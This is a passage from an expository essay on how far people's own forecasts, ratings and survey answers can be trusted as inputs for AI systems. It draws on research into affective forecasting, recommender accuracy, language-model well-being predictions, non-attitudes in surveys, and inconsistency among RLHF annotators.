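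Two people can share a neutral point and still use units of different sizes, just as two thermometers can agree on zero but have degrees of different sizes. The physicians' ratings are some evidence about the size of the units, but physicians judge pain partly by winces and groans. If a stoical patient in severe pain shows little of it and reports a 3, the patient's and the physician's ratings would both be too low.

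In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the problem with vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They asked 300 British adults to rate the life satisfaction of five characters, ranging from someone who loves their job, family and sports to someone who is too ill to work and always lonely. If one participant gives the middle character a 7 and another gives a 5, a researcher can treat those numbers as equivalent and adjust the participants' other answers accordingly.

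The adjustment works only if participants agree on how good each character's life is and differ only in how they use the scale. Someone who gives the lonely character a very low score may use the scale harshly, or may consider loneliness worse than other participants do. To limit the second possibility, Cooper and colleagues told participants to assume that every character cared about career, relationships and fitness, and to judge from the character's point of view. That probably helps, but participants still have to imagine how bad such a life would feel.

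Even if everyone used the same scale with even steps, that wouldn't settle how much each step is worth. In the same study, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble on better or worse ones. Most of their choices implied that a point of life satisfaction matters more to someone near the bottom of the scale than to someone near the top. Adding up people's scores treats every point as equal, a moral position these participants mostly rejected.

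The difficulty grows as a system does more with the numbers. To find the worst moment of the driver's commute, it needs only the order of her ratings. To decide whether to accept five extra minutes at 4 to avoid two minutes at 8, it also needs the steps on her scale to be even. Both uses involve only her own ratings, but the town has to compare ratings between people because the road scheme will lengthen some residents' drives to shorten others'. Residents who habitually use large numbers would then have more influence over where the road goes.

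## How well people predict their own future experience

In the road example, the resident valued a shorter commute at +10, but she had never driven one. Her +10 was a forecast of how good the shorter drive would feel, and after a few months she may find that she was wrong.

An AI system that helps someone choose a job, an apartment or a film depends on that person's forecasts of their own experience, because they have not yet lived through most of the options. These forecasts fit awkwardly into division, where the AI takes evaluations from people and facts from the best predictor, because the +10 is both an evaluation and a prediction. If someone else can predict the resident's enjoyment more accurately than she can, it seems that under division the AI should take even that figure from the other predictor.

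Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. People usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad. Most know that they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery, as Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) point out in *Immune Neglect*. But people often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness, according to the Happier Lives Institute's research review *Affective forecasting* (2025). This tendency, called the impact bias, includes overestimating both how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last.

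### Why people expect feelings to last

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons why people overestimate how long their feelings will last. People may picture the wrong event, since "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly or losing it suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. They may focus on the event and forget everything else that will happen afterwards. They may start from how they would feel in the first minute and adjust too little for how feelings change over time. They may have false theories about what makes people happy, and may never correct them if they misremember their own experiences. Some exaggeration is also useful, because a student who tells herself that failing algebra will ruin her life is more likely to skip a party and study.

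The remaining reason, and the one that most interested Gilbert and colleagues, is immune neglect. People are good at making the best of bad events. A woman whose fiancé breaks off their engagement may decide that he was never right for her. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system and argue that they work best when the person doesn't notice them. People therefore fail to foresee their own recovery. Because people don't need to recover from good events, immune neglect should distort only their forecasts of bad ones.

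According to the Happier Lives Institute, people misjudge the life of someone with incurable blindness because they imagine the shock of becoming blind rather than what it is like to be blind.

People can also project their present mood onto the future. A driver surveyed in a traffic jam may predict a miserable year, but give a much milder forecast on a quiet Sunday. This error can go in either direction, so an AI system could reduce it by asking her on several days. Repeating the question would not help with immune neglect, because she would fail to anticipate her recovery each time.

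### Tenure, breakups and a lost election

In the best-known test of the impact bias, Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure or failing to get it. Tenure is a permanent post, and those who miss it usually have to leave. The researchers compared these forecasts with the happiness reported by 67 people who had gone through the same decision in the previous ten years.

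| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points over the first five years, but the reported difference was 0.53. They were roughly right about the following five years, so they expected to recover but thought it would take longer than it did.

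Only seven of the respondents in this famous study had failed to get tenure in the last five years, so the true gap could easily be much larger than 0.53, or zero. Gilbert and colleagues also acknowledge that the two groups may have differed from the start. The assistant professors who would have suffered most from being denied tenure may have worked hardest to get it, so those who failed would tend to be the ones who minded less.

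To get around this problem, they followed the same people before and after an event that none of them could control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but a month later it was 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had expected to be. As immune neglect would predict, the Richards voters had also raised their rating of how good a governor Bush would be, from 2.93 to 3.60, though he had not yet taken office and they had not expected to change their minds.

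In a survey of 532 students, forecasts were again more accurate for good events than for bad ones. Single students expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported 5.91 if theirs had lasted up to six months and 5.71 if it had lasted longer. But students who had never had a breakup expected to be at 3.89 two months after one, while those whose relationship had ended within the past two months reported 5.42. Pooling the three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found a sizable bias for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and almost none for good ones (0.02 to 0.12).

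They then tried to produce the effect in the laboratory. In one experiment, students received an unflattering personality assessment either from a computer program, which they could easily dismiss, or from a team of skilled clinicians. Across such experiments, people predicting their reactions expected to feel equally bad whether or not the bad news would be easy to explain away.

These findings correct people's predictions of how they will feel, but they don't undermine people's other reasons for wanting something. An assistant professor may want tenure for the security it gives her family or the freedom to finish a book, and she would still lack both if she were denied it and her mood recovered. An AI system that used the findings to discount people's fears would overlook such reasons. It might tell the professor not to worry about tenure, or accept a decision that hurts someone on the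 grounds that they will get over it.

### Living in California

People can overestimate how much a change would matter to them even when they correctly predict its immediate effects. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, such as the weather and their job prospects. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Both groups used a scale from −5 to +5.

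After adjustment for differences between the student populations, Californian students were 0.01 points more satisfied with their own lives than Midwestern students. But Midwestern students expected Californians to be more satisfied by 0.57 points, and Californian students expected a difference of 0.64. Both groups correctly expected Californians to be happier with their climate. Californians rated their winter weather about four points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs, but the weather hardly affected how the students judged their lives as a whole.

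Schkade and Kahneman call this a *focusing illusion*. When people judge a whole life while attending to one part of it, they give that part too much weight. People comparing California with Ohio think about sunshine, but people who live in California mostly think about exams, friends and money. The students also rated climate as more important for someone living in the other region than for someone in their own (3.28 versus 3.06 on a five-point scale).

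The same illusion affects judgments of the present. Schkade and Kahneman describe an experiment in which researchers asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. An AI system that asked the resident about traffic and then about her life would probably overestimate how much traffic worsens her life.

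Knowing someone with a condition seems to weaken the illusion. In a survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% for a bad mood and 53% for a good one. This difference matters when health services ask the public to rate illnesses they have never had.

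The California study is limited as evidence about forecasts because no student moved, and the students made predictions about a similar student elsewhere instead of their own future. Californians and Midwesterners may also have judged their lives by different local standards, which would hide a real difference in how good their lives felt. Local standards did not erase the large gap in satisfaction with the weather, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

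Some arithmetic shows how large the error can become. Suppose the resident correctly predicts that a shorter commute will make her feel 4 points better while driving. She drives for one of her sixteen waking hours, so her average waking hour improves by

4 × 1/16 = 0.25

If the calmer drive also lifts her mood by one point for the next four hours, her average for the day rises by another 1 × 4/16 = 0.25 points. A forecast of +4 would be accurate for the drive but eight times too high for the day as a whole. An AI system could therefore ask her how the new drive would feel and use her calendar to work out how much of her day it would take up.

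### How much of the error comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that people are better at predicting their feelings than psychologists' studies had made them appear. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people answer the first question as if it meant how they will feel *about the event*.

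They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half of the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the victory, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

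After the election, the accuracy of people's predictions depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked about happiness in general, both Obama's and McCain's supporters had predicted stronger reactions than they reported, and the correlation between predictions and reports was only 0.30. When the researchers asked about happiness with Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, Obama's were slightly happier than predicted, and the correlation was 0.89. That correlation is partly due to people knowing which side they were on, but this can't explain why the overestimation disappeared.

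In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general question and then had them choose between two descriptions of what it meant. Three quarters misread it, choosing the description about how they would feel when the election came to mind. These students predicted more happiness than those who had understood the question.

Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection in 1998. They argued that people who forget they will mostly be thinking about other things are making a real forecasting error, however the question is worded. They also asked laboratory participants about their feelings only minutes after the bad news, when nobody could have forgotten it.

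The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people misunderstand the question or their future. Levine and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with students awaiting an exam grade. Some students first said how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, without being reminded of the other things going on in their lives. Answering these two questions made their general forecasts less extreme. They expected a happiness of 5.14 after a disappointing grade, compared with 4.33 among students who answered only the usual question, and 7.38 instead of 8.44 after an unexpectedly good one. It is hard to explain why such a small clarification helped so much if the problem was only a failure of imagination. However, the extra questions may have prompted students to think about how little a grade matters, which would make the result harder to interpret.

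Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well*, mainly criticizing the meta-analysis by Levine and her coauthors. They said it left out many contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and averaged together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They also thought the results of the new experiments had other explanations. Levine and her coauthors answered that the pattern held after they made the exclusions and recodings their critics wanted. Forecasts were still more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or their feelings immediately after it, than when they reported how they felt in general after a delay.

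Neither side thinks people are good at predicting an event's effect on their general happiness. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which forecasts and later feelings correlated at an average of only 0.28. The two sides disagree about how much of the error comes from the person and how much from the researcher's question. For an AI system, it matters which kind of feeling a decision depends on. Someone buying a concert ticket needs to know how she will feel at the concert, and can probably predict that well. But the decision to move to another city depends on how she will feel on an ordinary day there, which is closer to the general happiness that people predict poorly.

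### Asking someone who has already been there

People can use another person's report, instead of their imagination, to predict how much they will enjoy something. Daniel Gilbert and three other psychologists tested this in a 2009 study of five-minute speed dates. According to Time magazine, each woman received either a photograph and short profile of the man she was about to meet or another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. She then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date.

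Hinterthuer's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do* describes a comparison of 25 women in which a report from another woman roughly halved the errors in their predictions. In another experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation, and they too did better when they knew only how another student had reacted. Gilbert concluded in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that someone else's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide than any information about the experience itself.

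The women did not believe this. Three quarters thought the profile would have forecast the date they had just been on more accurately. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, follow-up research found the same behavior in a Korean sample. People also expected reports from friends to be more useful than reports from strangers, though the two were equally useful.

The result may partly reflect social influence. If a woman enjoys a date more because she has heard that someone else did, the report helps cause the enjoyment it predicts. Speed dates also suit the method unusually well. Some men are better company than others, and a woman who has just spent five minutes with a man knows much more about that than a photograph and a list of favorite films reveal. Her report would have less of an advantage if the woman making the prediction already knew a good deal about him.

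### Predicting a film rating

A recommender system, a program that suggests films or products, predicts a person's reaction from the reported reactions of many others with similar tastes. If the speed-dating result held everywhere, such a system should predict people's enjoyment better than they can themselves.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found the opposite for films. They used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a certain film and, if not, how many stars they thought they would give it. Members made 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

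Chen and colleagues compared each guess with predictions from MovieLens and from recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One of these recommenders, matrix factorization, represents each member and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Another predicts it from the member's ratings of similar films. A combined model uses all of these forecasts, as well as facts about the film and the member.

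| | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The guesses also had almost no overall bias. Later ratings were on average 0.02 stars lower than members had expected, whereas MovieLens's predictions were half a star too high. Adding the guess to the combined model cut its squared error by 26%, while adding all the machine information to the guess brought no clear improvement over the guess alone.

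The members' advantage over the trained recommenders was less certain when ranking one person's films by preference. That comparison included only 77 members, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This exception is important because recommenders mostly rank things.

Members may have remembered their guess and repeated it as a rating, but the correlation was still 0.69 among ratings entered at least 30 days after the guess. Chen and colleagues also found 238 cases in which someone said they had not seen a film that they had rated at least 30 days earlier, typically about four years before. The guess could not have influenced the earlier rating, and the two still correlated at 0.67. In these cases, the recommenders did as well as the members' guesses or slightly better (0.69 to 0.73). They had plenty of data, because the films were mostly old and popular and the members had rated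 a great many others.

The largest limitation is that only 2.1% of the guesses led to a rating in the main sample. Because people watch what they expect to like, a rating followed 10.2% of the five-star guesses but 0.6% of the one-star guesses, so the study contains little evidence about films that people expected to hate. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of guesses, the members' lead grew, but this correction works only if the recorded information captures whatever made people rate some films and not others. The participants were also film enthusiasts who chose to answer a question that went unanswered in 98.8% of prompts. Chen and colleagues did not test recommenders based on language models.

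Films are also among the easiest things for people to make affective forecasts about. A MovieLens member may have watched hundreds of them and compared each one with what they had expected, whereas few professors go through a tenure decision twice. The question was also about the person's opinion of the film rather than their happiness in general, and Levine and colleagues found that people are accurate at this more specific kind of forecast. Finally, a star rating measures remembered utility, the person's verdict after the film is over. The study shows that people can predict these verdicts, which can differ from their experience during the film. Someone who gives a long, harrowing film five stars may not have enjoyed watching most of it.

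### What the recommender has no record of

Chen and colleagues explain their result with an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge behind economic decisions concerns particular circumstances. This knowledge is scattered among individuals, and no central authority can collect all of it. A recommender is like that central authority. It can draw on millions of ratings, but it has no record that someone found the trailer dull or that a trusted friend kept talking about the film.

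Their model of a rating shows where such knowledge matters:

yᵢₘ = qₘ + μᵢ + τᵢₘ + εᵢₘ

Here yᵢₘ is the rating that member i gives film m, qₘ is the film's general appeal, μᵢ is how generous the member is with stars, τᵢₘ is the match between this member and this film, and εᵢₘ is noise, such as the member's mood that evening. Other people's ratings are excellent evidence of qₘ. The member's own past ratings reveal μᵢ and the part of τᵢₘ that has already affected those ratings, and the member can supply the rest of τᵢₘ.

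If this is right, members' guesses should help predict the part of a rating that the film's and the member's average ratings don't. They did, correlating with that part at 0.63, compared with at most 0.47 for the recommenders. Members should also have the greatest advantage where data are scarce. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, their guesses correlated with the later ratings at 0.65, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorization and 0.13 for MovieLens. Their advantage also seemed larger for unfamiliar genres, though that evidence was weaker.

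The equation also helps explain why the results for films and speed dates differ. A woman learns little about a man's general appeal, q, from his profile, so another woman's report gives her the information she lacks. Members already have a fair idea of a film's q from its reputation before they watch it. The main unknown is then τ, and the member has the best information about that.

A recommender has to keep asking members for new guesses. When Chen and colleagues replaced members' current guess about a film with their earlier guesses about other films, including similar ones, they found no detectable benefit. Knowing how sure members were also helped little, and those who felt certain were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

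Hayek's argument is a reason to ask people about the particulars of their lives, but it doesn't show that they can predict how they will react to those particulars. An assistant professor knows things about her savings, her marriage and her half-finished book that no database contains, but she may not know how quickly people recover from losing a job. That knowledge is also scattered among many people, those who have lost one, and an AI system may be able to gather it much more easily than she can.

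### Language models as predictors of well-being

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models received facts about each person, such as income, health and employment, and predicted that person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

Their predictions were wrong by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. Ordinary linear regression, a simple statistical method fitted to other people's answers in the same survey, was wrong by 1.37. All the methods made their largest errors about people with low satisfaction, whom a system meant to support well-being most needs to identify.

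The models exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and most of them overestimated the benefit of education. They gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. They also greatly underestimated differences between countries. After accounting for personal circumstances, reported satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the errors partly to training data dominated by rich countries and partly to a reliance on associations between words.

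Some of these mistakes resemble the focusing illusion. People write about unemployment as a catastrophe and education as the way to a good life, so a model trained on their writing may reproduce what they *expect* to matter. It would then share the errors in human forecasts and be of little use in correcting them. The regression didn't have this problem because it used people's reports about their actual lives. Giving the models research findings from underrepresented countries improved their predictions substantially, though a gap remained.

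This evidence is already dated, because the four models, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or mid-sized even in 2025, and today's are far more capable. The models were also estimating people's present satisfaction from a few survey answers, not predicting how a particular person would feel after a change. But even the regression was wrong by well over a point. Income, health and marital status leave much of a person's satisfaction unexplained, and better reasoning cannot supply facts about a person that the model was never given.

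### Whom to rely on

For short, familiar experiences, such as a film, a meal or an evening with friends, an AI system should rely mainly on the person's own forecast and ask them about the specific option. It should give more weight to a model built from the person's past choices as the model gets more data, especially for ranking options the person knows little about.

When a person faces a large change she has never experienced, the system should give more weight to reports from people who have than to her own prediction. They can say how long the distress or excitement lasted and what an ordinary day was like a year later. The best reports come from studies that follow the same people before and after the change, since people who chose to move to California, for example, may already have been unusually fond of sunshine. The person can still add details about her own case, such as that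 her sister lives ten minutes from the new apartment.

Often the sensible course is to combine the sources. Suppose the resident expects a new job to improve her daily mood by 4 points, while similar people who took such a job report an average gain of 1. Her forecasts are typically wrong by 2 points, and the others' average is typically wrong about someone like her by 1. If the errors are independent and neither source tends to be too high or too low, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

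(4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 1.6

But forecasts of big changes tend to be too high. If past cases suggest that her 4 should be a 2, the estimate falls to 1.2. The system would need records of earlier forecasts and outcomes to make that correction, and should not base it on results from seven professors in Texas.

A language model is most useful here for finding relevant reports and noticing which parts of a person's situation those reports leave out. Its unaided guess about how someone will feel should count for less than either that person's own forecast or good data on similar people, at least until researchers have compared current models' predictions with what people later feel.

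When nobody has lived through anything similar, all of these sources are weak, and a trial is better. The resident could drive the proposed route for a week or rent in the new city for a month, which would replace part of the forecast with a report of experience. Training an AI on ratings people give after an outcome likewise relies on experience rather than prediction.

When the sources disagree, the system should show her the disagreement. Most of the women on the speed dates would have rejected the more accurate source, so just saying that other people know better is unlikely to persuade anyone. If the system tells her that people who made the same move stopped noticing the sunshine by spring, she can check that against her own reasons for going.

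## What people's answers about distant matters contain

People misjudge their own pain, moods and futures, so even their answers about their own lives need correcting. The proposal gives those answers extra weight on the assumption that answers about more distant matters are worse. Someone's opinion on foreign aid may express a considered value or a mistaken belief, or they may have made it up on the spot to satisfy the interviewer. An AI system trained on such answers receives the same data in all three cases.

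### Answers with no opinion behind them

An answer is a *non-attitude* if the person who gives it holds no opinion on the question. The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side as they had two years earlier, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

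How stable people's answers were depended on the subject. Party loyalties hardly changed. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation, fair treatment of Black workers and government job guarantees, less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Converse concluded that answers become less stable as a subject becomes more remote from people's lives, though the housing and power question shows that a domestic question can also be remote if it is abstract enough.

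He explained the pattern with what he called a black-and-white model. Suppose a share *s* of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin at each interview. The share who take the same side twice is then

s + (1 − s)/2

If that share is 13 in 20, *s* is 0.3, so only three people in ten have a real opinion. The model also implies that the time between interviews makes no difference, because a coin flip is as unpredictable after two years as after four. Converse did find that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers would have been worse predictors. The model fitted the question about housing and power almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, and he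 attributed this to a few people who had really changed their minds.

Other researchers reanalyzed the same interviews and concluded that people had steady views but that vague wording made their answers inconsistent. Smith (1981) reviews several of these reanalyses in *Nonattitudes*. Converse's partial reply was that people who had raised a subject without prompting gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording worked well enough for those who cared. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum from no opinion through loose impressions to settled views.

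Converse also found that different people care about different issues. One man might follow racial policy and ignore foreign aid, while his neighbor does the opposite. An AI system that discounted everyone's views on foreign aid would therefore discount the neighbor's real opinion along with the answers people gave at random.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. A third of them took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's notice *Vanity Fair* (2019). Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure laws in a national survey that Smith describes, and 26% to 31% of people offered opinions.

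Many of these people were guessing what the question meant. Some supported the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure laws, because they thought it was a measure against inflation. They really did dislike inflation, but they were wrong about the law, which dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise found that British respondents asked about invented issues worked out a likely meaning and answered in line with their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day, rather than at random.

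Averaging the answers from a big sample largely cancels out random guesses, but adding more people will not remove a shared misreading, because it pushes everyone who makes it in the same direction.

Researchers can avoid many pseudo-opinions by offering "don't know" as an answer. In a 1978 experiment that Smith reports, 4.7% of respondents said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer explicitly offered that option. But not everyone who declines to take a side lacks a view. In American election surveys from 1956 and 1960, between a third and two fifths of those who took no side were torn between the two.

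Ignorance of the facts doesn't prove that an opinion is empty either. In a Gallup poll, 96% of people had a view on how important it was to balance the federal budget, though only 3% knew it was unbalanced and roughly by how much. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is. Because the conservative objects to minimum wages on principle, learning the figure might not change his mind. Under division, an AI system should keep his principle and look up the wage.

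### Why ignorance can be reasonable

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it often makes sense for a voter to remain uninformed. Learning about a policy takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result. If P is the chance that a person's vote decides the election, B is what the better outcome is worth to her and C is the cost of finding out which outcome is better, studying the question pays only if

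P × B > C

Suppose a voter spends an evening studying trade policy. If the right policy would be worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, her expected gain is a tenth of a cent. If she spent the evening comparing two routes home instead, she might save ten minutes every working day. She would also find out quickly if she chose the wrong route, but she might never learn whether she voted for the wrong trade policy.

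The calculation changes if she cares about other people. A policy worth $10 to each of 300 million people has a total value of $3 billion, so a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $300, which would justify an evening's reading. People also cannot judge the value of facts they have never heard of, so some of their ignorance may be an oversight rather than a sensible choice. Scholars still disagree about whether voters' ignorance is rational, and three chapters of *The Nature of Belief Systems Reconsidered*, a collection of essays on Converse's article, discuss the question.

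Downs attributes the ignorance to people's incentives, not their ability. His argument suggests that they would know more about distant matters if learning took less effort or their answers had more effect. A farmer who depends on a crop subsidy probably knows its rules better than most economists do.

### Fine at home, bad in the country

When researchers ask the same people about their own lives and about the wider world, the answers about the world are often much gloomier. The latest example comes from the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), for which the American central bank surveyed nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025. It compares favorable ratings of people's own finances ("doing okay" or "living comfortably") with favorable ratings of the economy ("good" or "excellent"):

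| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own finances | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Local economy | 63% | 38% | 45% |
| National economy | 50% | 18% | 26% |

Americans' favorable answers about their own finances are consistent with their poor ratings of the national economy. If 73% of adults are managing, 27% are not, and a person who is managing can reasonably think poorly of an economy in which a quarter of adults struggle. The scales also differ, since "okay" counts as favorable for a household while "only fair" counts as unfavorable for the economy. The size of the gap in any one year therefore means little, but its growth from 25 points in 2019 to 47 in 2025 is more informative.

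Even that growth may partly reflect real trouble that doesn't show up in the steady average. The share of Black adults who were at least doing okay fell by five points in a year, to 60%. And 58% of all adults said price changes had left them financially worse off than the year before. This answer is also about their own lives, and it fits the gloomy view of the economy better than the 73% does.

Outside evidence can help decide which answer to use. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) suggests that the gap may explain why Americans kept spending while other measures of economic sentiment hit record lows. If so, people's reports about their own finances are the better guide to their spending, though they could still be a worse guide to whether a recession is coming.

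Guesses about other people's happiness are easier to check. In its 2016 *Perils of Perception* survey, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 40 countries what share of their compatriots would say they were happy. The average guess was 44%, but in surveys about 86% said they were. Both numbers describe what people say about their happiness, so the guesses were too low on average. But if people overlook their own background tension, as the philosopher Daniel Haybron suspects, or tell interviewers they are happier than they feel, then 86% overstates how many are happy.

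### Is everyone else getting worse?

In the most ambitious comparison, *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 how other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. They then collected 107 questions about current behavior, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Those answers barely changed over the years, so the researchers concluded that the decline is an illusion.

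They also asked 283 Americans how kind, honest, nice and good people had been in 2005 and were in 2020, on a seven-point scale. Participants rated both people in general and the people in their own everyday lives:

| Change from 2005 to 2020 | People in general | People they knew |
|---|---|---|
| The same individuals, 15 years on | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Newcomers compared with those they replaced | −0.44 | −0.23 |

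People thought that individuals in general had become slightly worse but that those they knew had improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad things about strangers, partly because the news media focus on bad behavior, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the past.

This explanation gives only limited support to trusting people's judgments about those close to them. According to Mastroianni and Gilbert, what people know about their friends and relatives is mostly positive, so this sample is also skewed, but in the opposite direction. People also choose their friends, and kind people probably have more friends than unkind people do.

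The claim that morality has not declined is open to more serious doubt. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critique from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most of the questions about current behavior cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few longer series, the share of Americans who consider other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert counted such changes as negligible because the survey year explained very little of the variation in answers, in this case 0.8%.

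Even a large change in trust can produce such a small figure. If the share expressing trust falls steadily from 45% to 30%, its variance over the period is 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019. Individual yes-or-no answers with an average of 37.5% have a variance of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The change over time therefore accounts for about 0.8% of the variance in answers, even though trust falls by a third. The rest is variation between people interviewed in the same year.

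Another blog post, *Bad to worse?* (2026), disputes the finding that Americans have complained of moral decline at a constant rate. The 177 questions include more than 70 different wordings, and pooling them can hide a trend. The author tracked a single question over time and found a clear fall in satisfaction with the country's direction on morals and ethics, though another common question showed no clear trend.

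The Astral Codex Ten critique also reads the complaint differently. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality means going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. By that standard, much did decline, and no survey about letting strangers go first in line would change her mind. "Morality is declining" combines a factual claim with a moral standard, so an AI system that treated it as just a false belief about the world would discard her standard too.

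A gap between near and distant answers therefore can't show by itself which is right. That takes a third source, such as crime records, spending figures or other people's own reports. Such a source shows that the distant guesses about happiness were wrong, but researchers still disagree about what source to use for morality.

### The same problem in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose doubts about RLHF came up at the start, apply this research to the people who rate AI responses. They divide ratings into four types, illustrated here with scores out of 100 that one annotator gave to the same response on different occasions:

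| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
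| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

A constructed preference is one that people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The annotator who scored the reply about West may have thought it balanced on one day and evasive on another. Both reactions reveal something about what she values, so Ghafouri and colleagues would not simply discard such ratings.

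They propose four tests of consistency. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, show two responses in the opposite order, or check whether an annotator takes similar positions on different items about the same value. They applied the first two tests to existing data. In the PRISM dataset, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

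Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the item was identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. All the inconsistencies on routine content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while those on questions of value were mostly constructed preferences. This result partly follows from their definitions, which reserved "non-attitude" for content that gives nobody a plausible reason to prefer anything. Still, it runs against a simple reading of Converse, because the emptiest ratings were about trivial matters and those on contested values usually reflected some preference.

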